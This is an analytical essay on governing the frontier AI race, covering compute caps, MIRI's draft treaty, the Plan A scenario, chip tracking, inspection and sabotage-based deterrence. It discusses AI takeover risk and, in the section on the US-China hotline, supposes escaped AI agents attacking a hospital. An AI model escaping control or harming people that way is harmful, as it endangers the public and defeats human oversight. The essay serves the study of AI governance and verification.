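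In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) slightly prefer the compute cap to the waiting period. They would ideally combine the two, because the cap slows research immediately while the wait has more effect later.

### A lawsuit to stop frontier development

On 12 November 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite statements by the companies' leaders about the dangers of AI.

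A court order could stop all five companies before any catastrophe, so none would fall behind the others. That makes it a better remedy for racing than damages, but a harder one to win. Under California's unfair competition law, private plaintiffs must show they have lost money or property. A judge would also have to decide which models count as the most advanced and make sure the companies stopped working on them. Developers outside the case could continue. Even if the suit fails, executives may respond by saying less about the dangers of their products.

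### Would development move abroad?

Opponents of national rules often argue that such rules would drive AI development abroad, because American companies might relocate or foreign rivals might overtake them.

Developers would find it difficult to move abroad because frontier development depends on enormous data centers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its sample in March 2025, and China had 15%. The sample covered only a minority of the world's capacity, but the five frontier developers with the most compute are all American. Replacing their data centers abroad would take years and require chips whose export the US government can restrict. Congress could also write a law that covers American companies' computers in other countries.

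The possibility that foreign rivals would take the lead is more serious. Lifland and colleagues put the American lead over China at four to eight months. They estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. They add that the United States could speed up again if China came close.

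This makes a delay of a few months look acceptable. A year's delay is riskier because it would use up most of the estimated lead, even though China would take longer to catch a country that had slowed down than one that had stopped. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would require many years of slower development, and therefore probably an agreement with China.

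## Would a hard cap on training compute remove the prize of racing?

Licenses and waiting periods can make a race slower or more careful, but the first company to get through them still pulls ahead. Supporters of a compute cap want to take away most of what there is to win. The cap would be a legal or treaty limit on training compute, or on the computing capacity used for AI. Their argument goes like this:

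1. An AI that would give its owner a decisive advantage takes more than a certain amount of compute to train.
2. Nobody may use that much, and nobody can do so in secret.
3. The developer that reaches the limit first therefore gets a head start in selling ordinary products, but can't go on to build the decisive one.

Suppose a month's lead earns a company $1 billion in extra sales and adds 2 percentage points to its chance of a decisive advantage worth $1 trillion. The added chance makes the month worth another $20 billion. If everyone expects a cap to put that advantage out of reach, only the $1 billion remains. If the company sees a 10% chance that the advantage will stay within reach despite the cap, the month is worth $3 billion. At 50%, it is worth $11 billion.

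A reporting threshold barely changes these sums. California's SB 53 lets a company train a model with any amount of compute above 10²⁶ FLOP, as long as it publishes and follows a safety framework. If the paperwork costs $10 million, the month's lead is still worth almost $21 billion.

### Limits a thousandfold apart

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, made one of the best-known proposals in *Close the Gates* (2024). He called for indefinite limits on the compute that goes into any one neural network and on how fast the network runs. GPT-4 had taken about 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and Aguirre thought this might be the border between AI that competes with people and AI that surpasses them.

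*Keep the Future Human*, a longer version published in 2025, sets higher limits, and its appendixes describe how they might take effect. The US government would first ask companies to stop any training run that might exceed the limit. Within about a year, companies would have to register their larger runs, and chips in big clusters would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep running. An international agency would later oversee the limits and could lower them to make up for better algorithms.

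The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely, proposes much stricter rules in its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

| | Keep the Future Human | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on training above | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
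| Registration or monitoring of training from | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²² FLOP |
| Further training of existing models | Counts toward the same total | At most 10²³ FLOP |
| Running a model | At most 10²⁰ FLOP per second | No speed limit |
| Research on better algorithms | No limit | Restricted |

Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP was more compute than any model had used when he proposed it. MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is less than the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used, and a training run at MIRI's limit costs about a million dollars. MIRI set its cap so low because nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, and it describes even this cap as a gamble.

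### Why compute?

MIRI would prefer to limit dangerous capabilities directly, but testers can measure those only after a model exists, when it may be too late to contain it. A developer can, however, estimate training compute beforehand.

Compute also depends on machines that are hard to make and hard to hide. One company, ASML, makes the equipment that etches the most advanced AI chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of the chips. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train. At 40% of their top speed, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100s would need about 290 days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, and they would draw about 140 megawatts the whole time. A government can find a site like that from its electricity supply, but a better training method is harder to detect because it can be sent in an email.

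Compute is still a crude measure. Aguirre calls it a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk.

### Which side of the line is the prize on?

A cap on training compute can't remove the prize of racing if developers can win it without exceeding the cap. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP in training. Extrapolating the trend gave about 30 such models by the start of 2027. The largest training run in Epoch AI's key findings is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The LessWrong post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* speculates that Claude Mythos 5 took 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

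A cap of 10²⁶ would therefore have ruled out some of the largest models, but not most of the Claude models released in 2026, which Anthropic says used less. A cap of 10²⁷ would have allowed nearly every model built so far. If a model below the cap can automate AI research, the cap will not remove the prize, because companies will race to build that model.

### How fast would the cap have to fall?

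Better algorithms and data let developers get the same capability from less compute. If efficiency triples every year, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP will match today's run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 2.1 years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024.

The figure of 3x a year comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which studied 231 models and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes a similar estimate based on prices. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, it estimates that better algorithms cut the price of achieving a fixed score on graduate-level science questions by a factor of 3.2 each year.

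More recent estimates are higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho gave a best guess of 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, counting every stage of training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its 60x estimate from one way of averaging the data. The estimates vary so much partly because companies rarely publish their training compute and because models outgrow benchmarks too quickly to be tracked on any one of them for long.

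To keep the best legal model equally capable, a government would have to lower the cap as fast as efficiency rises:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until 10²⁶ FLOP can do what 10²⁷ did | Necessary cut in the cap each month | Where a 10²⁶ cap would be after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 3.3 years | 6% | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 3x | 2.1 years | 9% | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 10x | 1 year | 17% | 10²⁴ |
| 50x | 7 months | 28% | 4 × 10²² |

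If the cap had to fall tenfold each year, it would reach 10²² FLOP within four years. Sixteen H100s can do that much computation in about a week, and MIRI doubts that inspectors could reliably find so few chips. Even a government willing to keep lowering the cap would eventually be unable to enforce it.

A real cap might weaken more slowly than the table suggests, because some of the measured gains come from distillation, in which a small model learns from the answers of a larger one. Estimates usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model. Ho points out that distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities but doesn't give developers access to higher ones. Under a cap, nobody could legally train a model above the limit for others to copy.

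The gains from some algorithms also grow with compute. In one set of experiments, a modern version of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Developers who can't increase their compute would miss these further gains. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which capability eventually stalls if compute is fixed, no matter how good the algorithms become.

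That extreme case seems inconsistent with recent progress. Ho notes that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. A cap would likely slow efficiency gains, but it is unclear by how much.

### Longer thinking

If a cap covered only pretraining, companies would move their compute to reinforcement learning. Keep the Future Human avoids this by counting all the compute used to train a model, prepare its data, and train any larger model it learned from.

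Inference, which means running a finished model, is harder to limit. Reasoning models give better answers when they work on a problem for longer. According to Ho's survey of estimates, early reasoning models improved on some benchmarks by as much as they would have with about ten times as much training compute.

Aguirre's speed limit is supposed to deal with this, but the limit is 10²⁰ FLOP per second, roughly what 100,000 H100s can do. Aguirre estimates that a model like GPT-4 needs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to process text as fast as a person. One system could therefore legally do the work of at least 10,000 such models running at that speed.

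A cap on a company's total computing capacity would help, because it would limit training and inference together. It would also be costly, since the company uses the same chips to serve its customers.

### Many small experiments

A cap on the compute used in each training run doesn't limit the number of runs. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s. At 40% of top speed, it could complete about 140 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in a year.

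Keep the Future Human doesn't count discarded trial models, so a company could try hundreds of ideas and count only the run that combined the best ones. Transformer reports that companies already experiment this way before they commit to a long and expensive run.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) checked how many past innovations researchers could still have made under various caps, and concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But a University of Chicago team reports in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest past advances took a great deal of compute to develop and validate. A cap could therefore delay the most important advances even if it left researchers enough compute to develop most others.

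Capping total capacity would force developers to divide a limited supply of chips among experiments and customers. The cap would have to be tight, though, because doubling or halving it would barely change how many innovations it allowed. Larsen and Dean's limit on the share of compute used for capability research would also cover experiments, but they think the year it might gain is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover.

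### Distributed training

Developers can also split one run among many small sites. A group of 16 H100s would need two years at full speed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But 200 such groups, or 3,200 chips, could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in one year if they lost no time exchanging data. In practice, exchanging data would slow them down, and both frontier companies and smaller groups are publishing research on how to reduce that delay.

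Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, monitoring smaller clusters, or asking internet providers to look for the traffic that a training run split across sites would produce. A cap on total capacity would cover a company that divided a run among its registered sites, but not chips that the authorities don't know about.

### Models that already exist

If a developer trained a model above the cap just before it took effect, rivals could not legally match that model until their algorithms improved. Announcing a cap long in advance could therefore start a rush, as the deadline for large nuclear tests did in 1976. Aguirre's plan begins with a request from the American government, which would reduce this risk if it came without warning.

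Deleting the model might not reassure anyone. Barnett says that the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and that nobody knows how to prove every copy is gone. Under the counting rule in Keep the Future Human, the owner couldn't train the model further, because the original run would have used up the allowance.

A cap on total computing capacity would limit how many copies the owner could run, which matters most if the model can do AI research. But a thief would need only a few chips to run one copy.

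### Chips that pile up

Suppose a cap on training runs lasts two years, and companies keep buying chips to serve their customers. Epoch AI says Anthropic's spending on compute grows 4x a year. If the company's computing power grew at that rate, it would have 16 times as much when the cap ended. It could then finish a run that used to take 100 days in about six, or use 100 days for a run 16 times as large, and the race would resume faster than before.

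The growing stock of chips could also end the restraint early. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a leader and a follower, six months apart, that agree to stop advancing while each one's computing power keeps doubling every six months. If the follower secretly resumed at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader. If it resumed two years into the pause, it would need only 5.7 months, so the leader would have less time to notice and respond.

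In Gan's example, the pause is worthwhile for both sides only while catching up takes at least 6.9 months, which is true until about month 19. After that, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than they gain from the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to month 32. These dates depend on values that Gan assumed, but the problem arises whenever computing power keeps growing and nobody is allowed to use it for larger models.

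Governments could prevent a stockpile by capping total capacity too, but that would mean turning customers away. Raising the cap in steps, instead of lifting it all at once, would be less expensive. Doubling it every three months would spread a 16-fold increase over a year and give testers time to examine each new generation. Safety research during the cap would also make the eventual increase less dangerous. In Gan's model, a year of this research at the usual pace lowers the danger at every later level of capability by about 64%.

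### What people would give up

More capable AI might cure diseases or provide clean energy, and a cap would delay that. Aguirre thinks people could get most of the benefits they want from systems below the limits. Specialized AI often needs little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about one hundred-thousandth as much compute as GPT-4. Aguirre adds that humanity can't undo a catastrophe but can still build more powerful AI later, if it learns to do so safely.

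Waiting also harms people, because a cure that comes ten years late cannot help those who have died in the meantime. About 60 million people die each year. Even if more capable AI could prevent all of those deaths, a one-year delay would save more lives on average than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, since 1% of eight billion people is 80 million. If it lowered the chance by only a tenth of a point, it would save 8 million on average, far fewer than the 60 million it could lose. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how dangerous the next models are and whether researchers would use the extra time well.

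If efficiency improved rapidly, people would get better AI despite the cap, which would weaken this objection but also make the cap less protective.

### Racing on algorithms

If every company had to stay within the same compute limit, the one with the best algorithms would have the best model. Companies would then have more reason to hire each other's researchers and to keep their methods secret, including methods that could make other companies' models safer.

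A lead in algorithms may be easier to lose than a lead in chips, because employees who change jobs can take ideas with them but not chips. That would make the prize of racing smaller. But developers could still use discoveries made under a cap after it ended. If algorithms became 10 times as efficient each year for two years while the stock of chips grew 16-fold, lifting the cap would allow a training run equivalent to one with 1,600 times as much compute as before. If algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year instead, it would be equivalent to 144 times as much.

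Barnett thinks governments would need to restrict some AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months. They could track the fairly small number of people able to advance the frontier and interview them regularly. MIRI would also let monitored runs use only algorithms that existed before the agreement. These rules are much more intrusive than a limit on chips, and interviewing people would achieve little once AI systems did most of the research.

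### When the prize disappears and when it moves

Suppose that training a decisive AI would take 10²⁸ FLOP with today's methods. A fixed cap of 10²⁶ would keep it out of reach for about four years if training efficiency tripled annually, two years if it grew 10x a year, and 14 months at 50x. A company that expected the slowest rate might see little point in hurrying, but one that expected a faster rate would still want to be first and would put its effort into algorithms. A fixed cap on single runs would therefore mainly delay the prize rather than remove it.

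A cap comes much closer to removing the prize if it starts well below the dangerous level, falls as algorithms improve, and limits total computing capacity as well as individual training runs. Developers must also expect it to last, because a company that thinks the cap will end next year has a reason to collect chips and ideas now.

The cap must also cover every developer that could reach the decisive level. An American cap could remove the prize for OpenAI and Anthropic but leave it for a Chinese developer. Chinese developers would slow down somewhat too, as Lifland and colleagues expect, but probably not for as many years as a cap might need to last.

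## Could a treaty between states hold, and how would it be checked?

An American law can make OpenAI and Anthropic slow down, but Chinese developers could use the time to catch up. To illustrate the problem, Lifland and colleagues assume that a full-speed race has a 75% chance of ending in an AI takeover, and that strict American risk limits could lower this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. A treaty could allow a longer slowdown, because China would slow down too.

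States can sign a treaty without trusting each other if each expects to lose more than it gains by cheating. Suppose a state gains 10 if it cheats secretly and succeeds, and loses 30 if a rival discovers the cheating in time. It should then expect a net loss from cheating if the chance of discovery is above 25%. If success were worth 90, because the state expected superintelligence to make it dominant, the chance would have to be above 75% to deter it. Inspectors would therefore need to be much better at detecting cheating if governments saw AI as a decisive weapon than if they saw it mainly as a shared danger.

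The two governments would also have different reasons to sign. China is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* points out. The United States would give up its lead in return for protection against a Chinese accident and more time to avoid one of its own.

A treaty between the United States and China would eventually need other countries to join. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if only those two paused, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

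### MIRI's draft, article by article

| Articles | Main rules |
|---|---|
| I–II | No state builds superintelligence or lets anyone in its territory do so |
| III | The United States and China form an Executive Council, which acts only when both agree. A technical body does the daily work and can change limits for 30 days in an emergency |
| IV | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP. From 10²² FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve a run in writing, on site |
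| V | Within 120 days, states put every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared sites. They update the list at least every 90 days |
| VI | Monitors follow new chips from the factory to a declared site. Countries outside the agreement normally can't buy any |
| VII | Inspectors check what the chips are doing. Operators switch off chips that inspectors can't check |
| VIII–IX | No research that would bring superintelligence closer or make cheating harder to detect. States punish violators, and inspectors can interview researchers |
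| X | States share intelligence, protect whistleblowers and open suspected sites within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year |
| XI–XII | An accused state has five days to explain itself. Penalties range from sanctions to sabotage and military strikes on data centers |
| XIII–XIV | The technical body tests new models, and the members review the agreement every three years |
| XV | A state that wants to leave gives 12 months' notice and gives up its large clusters |

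MIRI calls restricting research "normally a bad idea" but considers it necessary here, because better algorithms would let developers train dangerous models on fewer chips. By one estimate, a single discovery, the transformer, cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, about two years' worth of ordinary progress. Researchers could still work on applications such as drug discovery and medical diagnosis. MIRI thinks monitoring is feasible because the top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff. For researchers who would lose their jobs, it cites as a model a program that kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work.

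The voting rules are a serious weakness. An inspection of a suspected site requires the consent of the whole Executive Council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own site. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, such an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it, although no member has ever requested one. As founders, the United States and China could also block any finding that they had broken the agreement. Article XII does let a state act alone if it has credible evidence of a violation, so the main threat holding the two countries to the agreement would be force.

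Part of the draft treaty is already out of date. MIRI wrote in 2025 that running existing models did not obviously do much to advance superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. A year later, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development. Inspectors would now also need to know what existing models are being used for.

### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposed a less restrictive deal, called Plan A. The scenario is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In it, the United States and China jointly control the supply of new AI chips, find nearly all existing ones, and move them to data centers that both countries can audit.

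| | MIRI's draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Not until it is safe, which could take decades | In 2040, after years of safety research |
| New frontier models | None above the training limit, with possible exceptions | Allowed below a capability ceiling that both countries raise together |
| Research on algorithms | Bans the most dangerous work | Slows it and makes the ideas public |
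| If the deal fails | Others may sabotage or strike the violator's data centers | Each side can disable or destroy the other's new computers |

In Plan A's scenario, developers pause in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the most brilliant people. They keep these systems in heavily guarded data centers and use them for alignment research. Going slower is also risky, because the deal might collapse before researchers finish or a hidden project might catch up. Astral Codex Ten, whose author wrote some of the scenario's text, reports that the group expects the two countries to locate 98.5% of existing chips. It calculates that a project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

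*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes an unusual way to prepare for a breakdown of the treaty. Each side's data centers would have kill switches that its rival controls, and would be built in third countries, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Each side could then destroy the other's new computers without attacking its territory, so a country would gain less by leaving the deal. But a government might also use a kill switch in an unrelated crisis, and hackers might try to trigger one.

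Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can reveal a violation but can't give a state a reason to stay in the deal as technology, leaders and relative power change. Both sides would also have to trust the inspectors, the monitoring equipment and the original count of chips. This need for trust is a strong objection to calling the plan "trustless," as its supporters do, but a weaker objection to the plan itself, since every arms treaty requires some trust.

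### Tracking the chips

Inspectors could start checking a treaty at the factories that make AI chips. One company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Inspectors would record each chip's serial number, follow the shipment and check that the same chip arrived at a declared data center.

Governments already track some chips, but not well. Epoch AI reports that American prosecutors indicted employees of the server maker Supermicro for allegedly diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips toward China. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, reports that smugglers have relabeled shipments as tea or toys. It found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers' reported stock implied about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2024, though CNAS considers this figure unreliable. Counting chips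 should be easier under a treaty, because the Chinese government, which now has little reason to keep smuggled chips out, would have promised to help find them.

Chips could also help report their own location. A server at a known place sends a chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometers of the server, because no signal travels faster than light. But someone who extracted the key could reply from a different place. MIRI thinks that chip features that can resist tampering by a state are probably two to five years away, and that adding them to existing chips could then take another one or two years.

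### Finding and inspecting the sites

Satellites can already find the largest data centers, as Epoch AI's study of Huawei's cooling units showed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends combining satellite images with other methods. Electricity use is another clue. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that xAI's Colossus needed about 300 megawatts in March 2025, as much as 250,000 households. But the leading machines do about 34% more computation per watt each year. If that continued for five years, a hidden site could do the same computation with less than a quarter of the power.

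Once inspectors know where a site is, they can count the chips, seal the equipment and install cameras. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already monitors nuclear facilities this way, with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. No comparable agency exists for AI. The two governments would have to train inspectors and agree on what to let them see, especially at military and intelligence data centers.

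### Checking what a cluster computes

Counting chips doesn't show whether they are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. One simple safeguard is to connect the chips with slow cables, because training usually requires them to exchange much more data than running a finished model does. Slow cables wouldn't stop existing models from being used for forbidden research, and developers are finding ways to train with less data exchange between chips.

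A more precise method is to repeat some of the work:

1. The operator records every job and gives the inspectors a digital fingerprint of the record, so that it can't change the record later.
2. The inspectors choose pieces of the work at random.
3. A small, sealed computer that both governments trust runs those pieces again.
4. The computer reports only whether the results match, so the inspectors never see the model or its users' data.

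If 1% of the pieces are false, checking 300 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* sketches a design for a verification system and says that checking only totals, such as the amount of computation used for training, is probably not enough.

Training is hard to check this way because each step depends on the ones before it. A commenter on *A system overview* says that repeating a run does not automatically give identical results, and that false alarms remain an unsolved problem. Suppose inspectors test 1,000 sites in a country each month and one is cheating. A test that catches 90% of cheats and wrongly flags 1% of honest sites would produce about ten false alarms a month, and only about one flag in twelve would be correct. MIRI's draft allows 20 inspections a year, and following up every flag would use them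 up in about two months.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, reaches the more optimistic conclusion that there are workable ways to check several kinds of agreement, even under pessimistic assumptions about the technology and politics. It predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices, so a treaty about data centers would be easier to check than one about drones.

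Plan A's supporters expect the necessary technology to take one or two years and the initial hardware to cost less than $10 billion. But Friedman notes that, even by the project's own assessment, many essential systems don't exist yet. The countries could begin counting chips and inspecting sites before those systems were ready, but they would have to switch off many of the chips or accept more risk.

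### A hidden site with 1,000 chips

MIRI's judgments suggest how the size of a secret site affects whether it would be detected. The times below assume H100s running at 40% of their top speed.

| Hidden H100s | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | How hard it is to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 7 hours | 1 month | Easy |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 3 days | 10 months | Probably fairly easy |
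| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 1 month | 8 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 0.14 MW | 10 months | 80 years | Perhaps quite difficult |

A thousand H100s would cost about $31 million at the 2025 price. The average server listing that CNAS found offered about 1,200 chips, so one seller might be able to supply them all. A site running them would use as much electricity as about 1,200 American households, and a factory could easily conceal that much demand.

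Nobody knows how likely inspectors would be to find a secret site, but invented numbers can illustrate how the chance grows with the length of a training run. Say that each year there is a 20% chance that auditors trace the missing chips, a 5% chance that someone notices the power or heat, and a 1% chance for each of 30 workers that they report the project. The combined chance of discovery is then 44% a year. The site could exceed MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, with less than a 5% chance of discovery during the run. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would take eight years, by which time the chance of discovery would be 99%.

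A government that protected the site could make discovery less likely by falsifying records and threatening workers. If this lowered the yearly chance of discovery to 10%, the chance over eight years would be only 57%. Inspectors should therefore expect to miss some small violations, and the treaty's limits should be strict enough that those violations aren't dangerous.

Plan A considers a much larger secret project, which in one branch of its scenario has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, compared with about 200 million worldwide in early 2029. At the H100's efficiency, those chips would use 700 megawatts, more than twice what Colossus needed in 2025. A state could divide them among 500 small sites, but if each had a 10% chance of being discovered in the first year, inspectors would find about 50 that year.

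### What earlier treaties show

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned an entire class of weapons but did not provide for inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a secret program that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned much more about the program after one of its leading scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. MIRI's draft offers whistleblowers and their families asylum, which might encourage people like him to come forward sooner.

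Nuclear inspections worked better, but they had a large gap. In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited the sites Iraq had declared while Iraq secretly tried to enrich uranium elsewhere, including in other buildings at the same complex. Inspectors discovered the full program only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency later gained more power to look for undeclared activities. An AI treaty that let inspectors visit only declared data centers would have the same gap.

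Inspectors did detect cheating in North Korea in 1992, when their samples suggested that the country had produced more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea refused a special inspection, left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Sanctions did not stop its weapons program. Inspectors can find traces of uranium and plutonium years later, whereas an AI training run may leave only a file that someone can copy and hide.

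### Deterrence without a treaty

States might also restrain each other by threatening sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, called this mutual assured AI malfunction. If one state tried to dominate AI, its rivals would disrupt the project, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks and escalating to strikes on data centers if necessary. Expecting this, no state would try. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in roughly this situation, and that states could make it more stable by agreeing on the steps of escalation and building data centers far from cities.

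The main advantage of this approach is that it requires no agreement. But a state has to know when to act, and critics such as Jason Ross Arnold doubt that it could. A rival's decisive advance might be an algorithm rather than a large building. METR's staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic with the company's cooperation and still thought its recent acceleration could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. A foreign intelligence service would usually know less, so it might attack too early or too late.

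Other critics, including researchers at the RAND Corporation, worry about escalation. States have sabotaged weapons programs before. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed many Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the United States and China both have them. A cyberattack might be safer than bombing, but engineers could repair the damage, and the attacked state might hide its next project better.

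MIRI's draft also relies on threats, but it tries to make them less dangerous. States would first try sanctions and other measures if they had time, and members would promise not to retaliate against a justified and limited attack. A government might not keep that promise after a rival had bombed its most valuable data center. Inspections would at least reduce the risk that either side attacked because of a false suspicion.

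### Where diplomacy stands

On 25 September 2026, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States announced that it and China would set up a channel for discussing AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' descriptions of the deal. It also includes a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange planned for November. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

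A hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If American AI agents escaped and attacked a Chinese hospital, for example, Washington could explain that it had not ordered the attack and help stop it. But the channel does not limit what either country may build. Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) reports that Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity.

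Britain has pushed for an AI compact in the G20, a group of major economies that it will chair in 2027. The United States, China and the European Union are all members, but Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of its chips, is not. Taiwan isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty either, but it accepts nuclear inspections under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA, and MIRI suggests a similar arrangement for AI. The G20's declarations aren't legally binding, so a compact would probably be more useful for setting common standards than for enforcing a limit.

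China has promoted a broader form of cooperation. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and the government published a plan that called for common safety standards and more help for developing countries. China's plan did not cap compute or capability. It does overlap with Plan A in emphasizing shared benefits. Plan A would give other countries access to AI and part of the wealth it creates in return for following the rules.

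MIRI suggests that states first set up secure communication channels, then add yearly confidential reports on the most important AI systems and advance notice of large training runs. Neither the reports nor the notices would require foreign inspectors. Washington and Moscow set up their nuclear hotline in 1963 and signed their first agreement limiting missiles nine years later. If a similar channel for AI opened in 2026, the same wait would put a treaty in 2035. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if there had been no deal.
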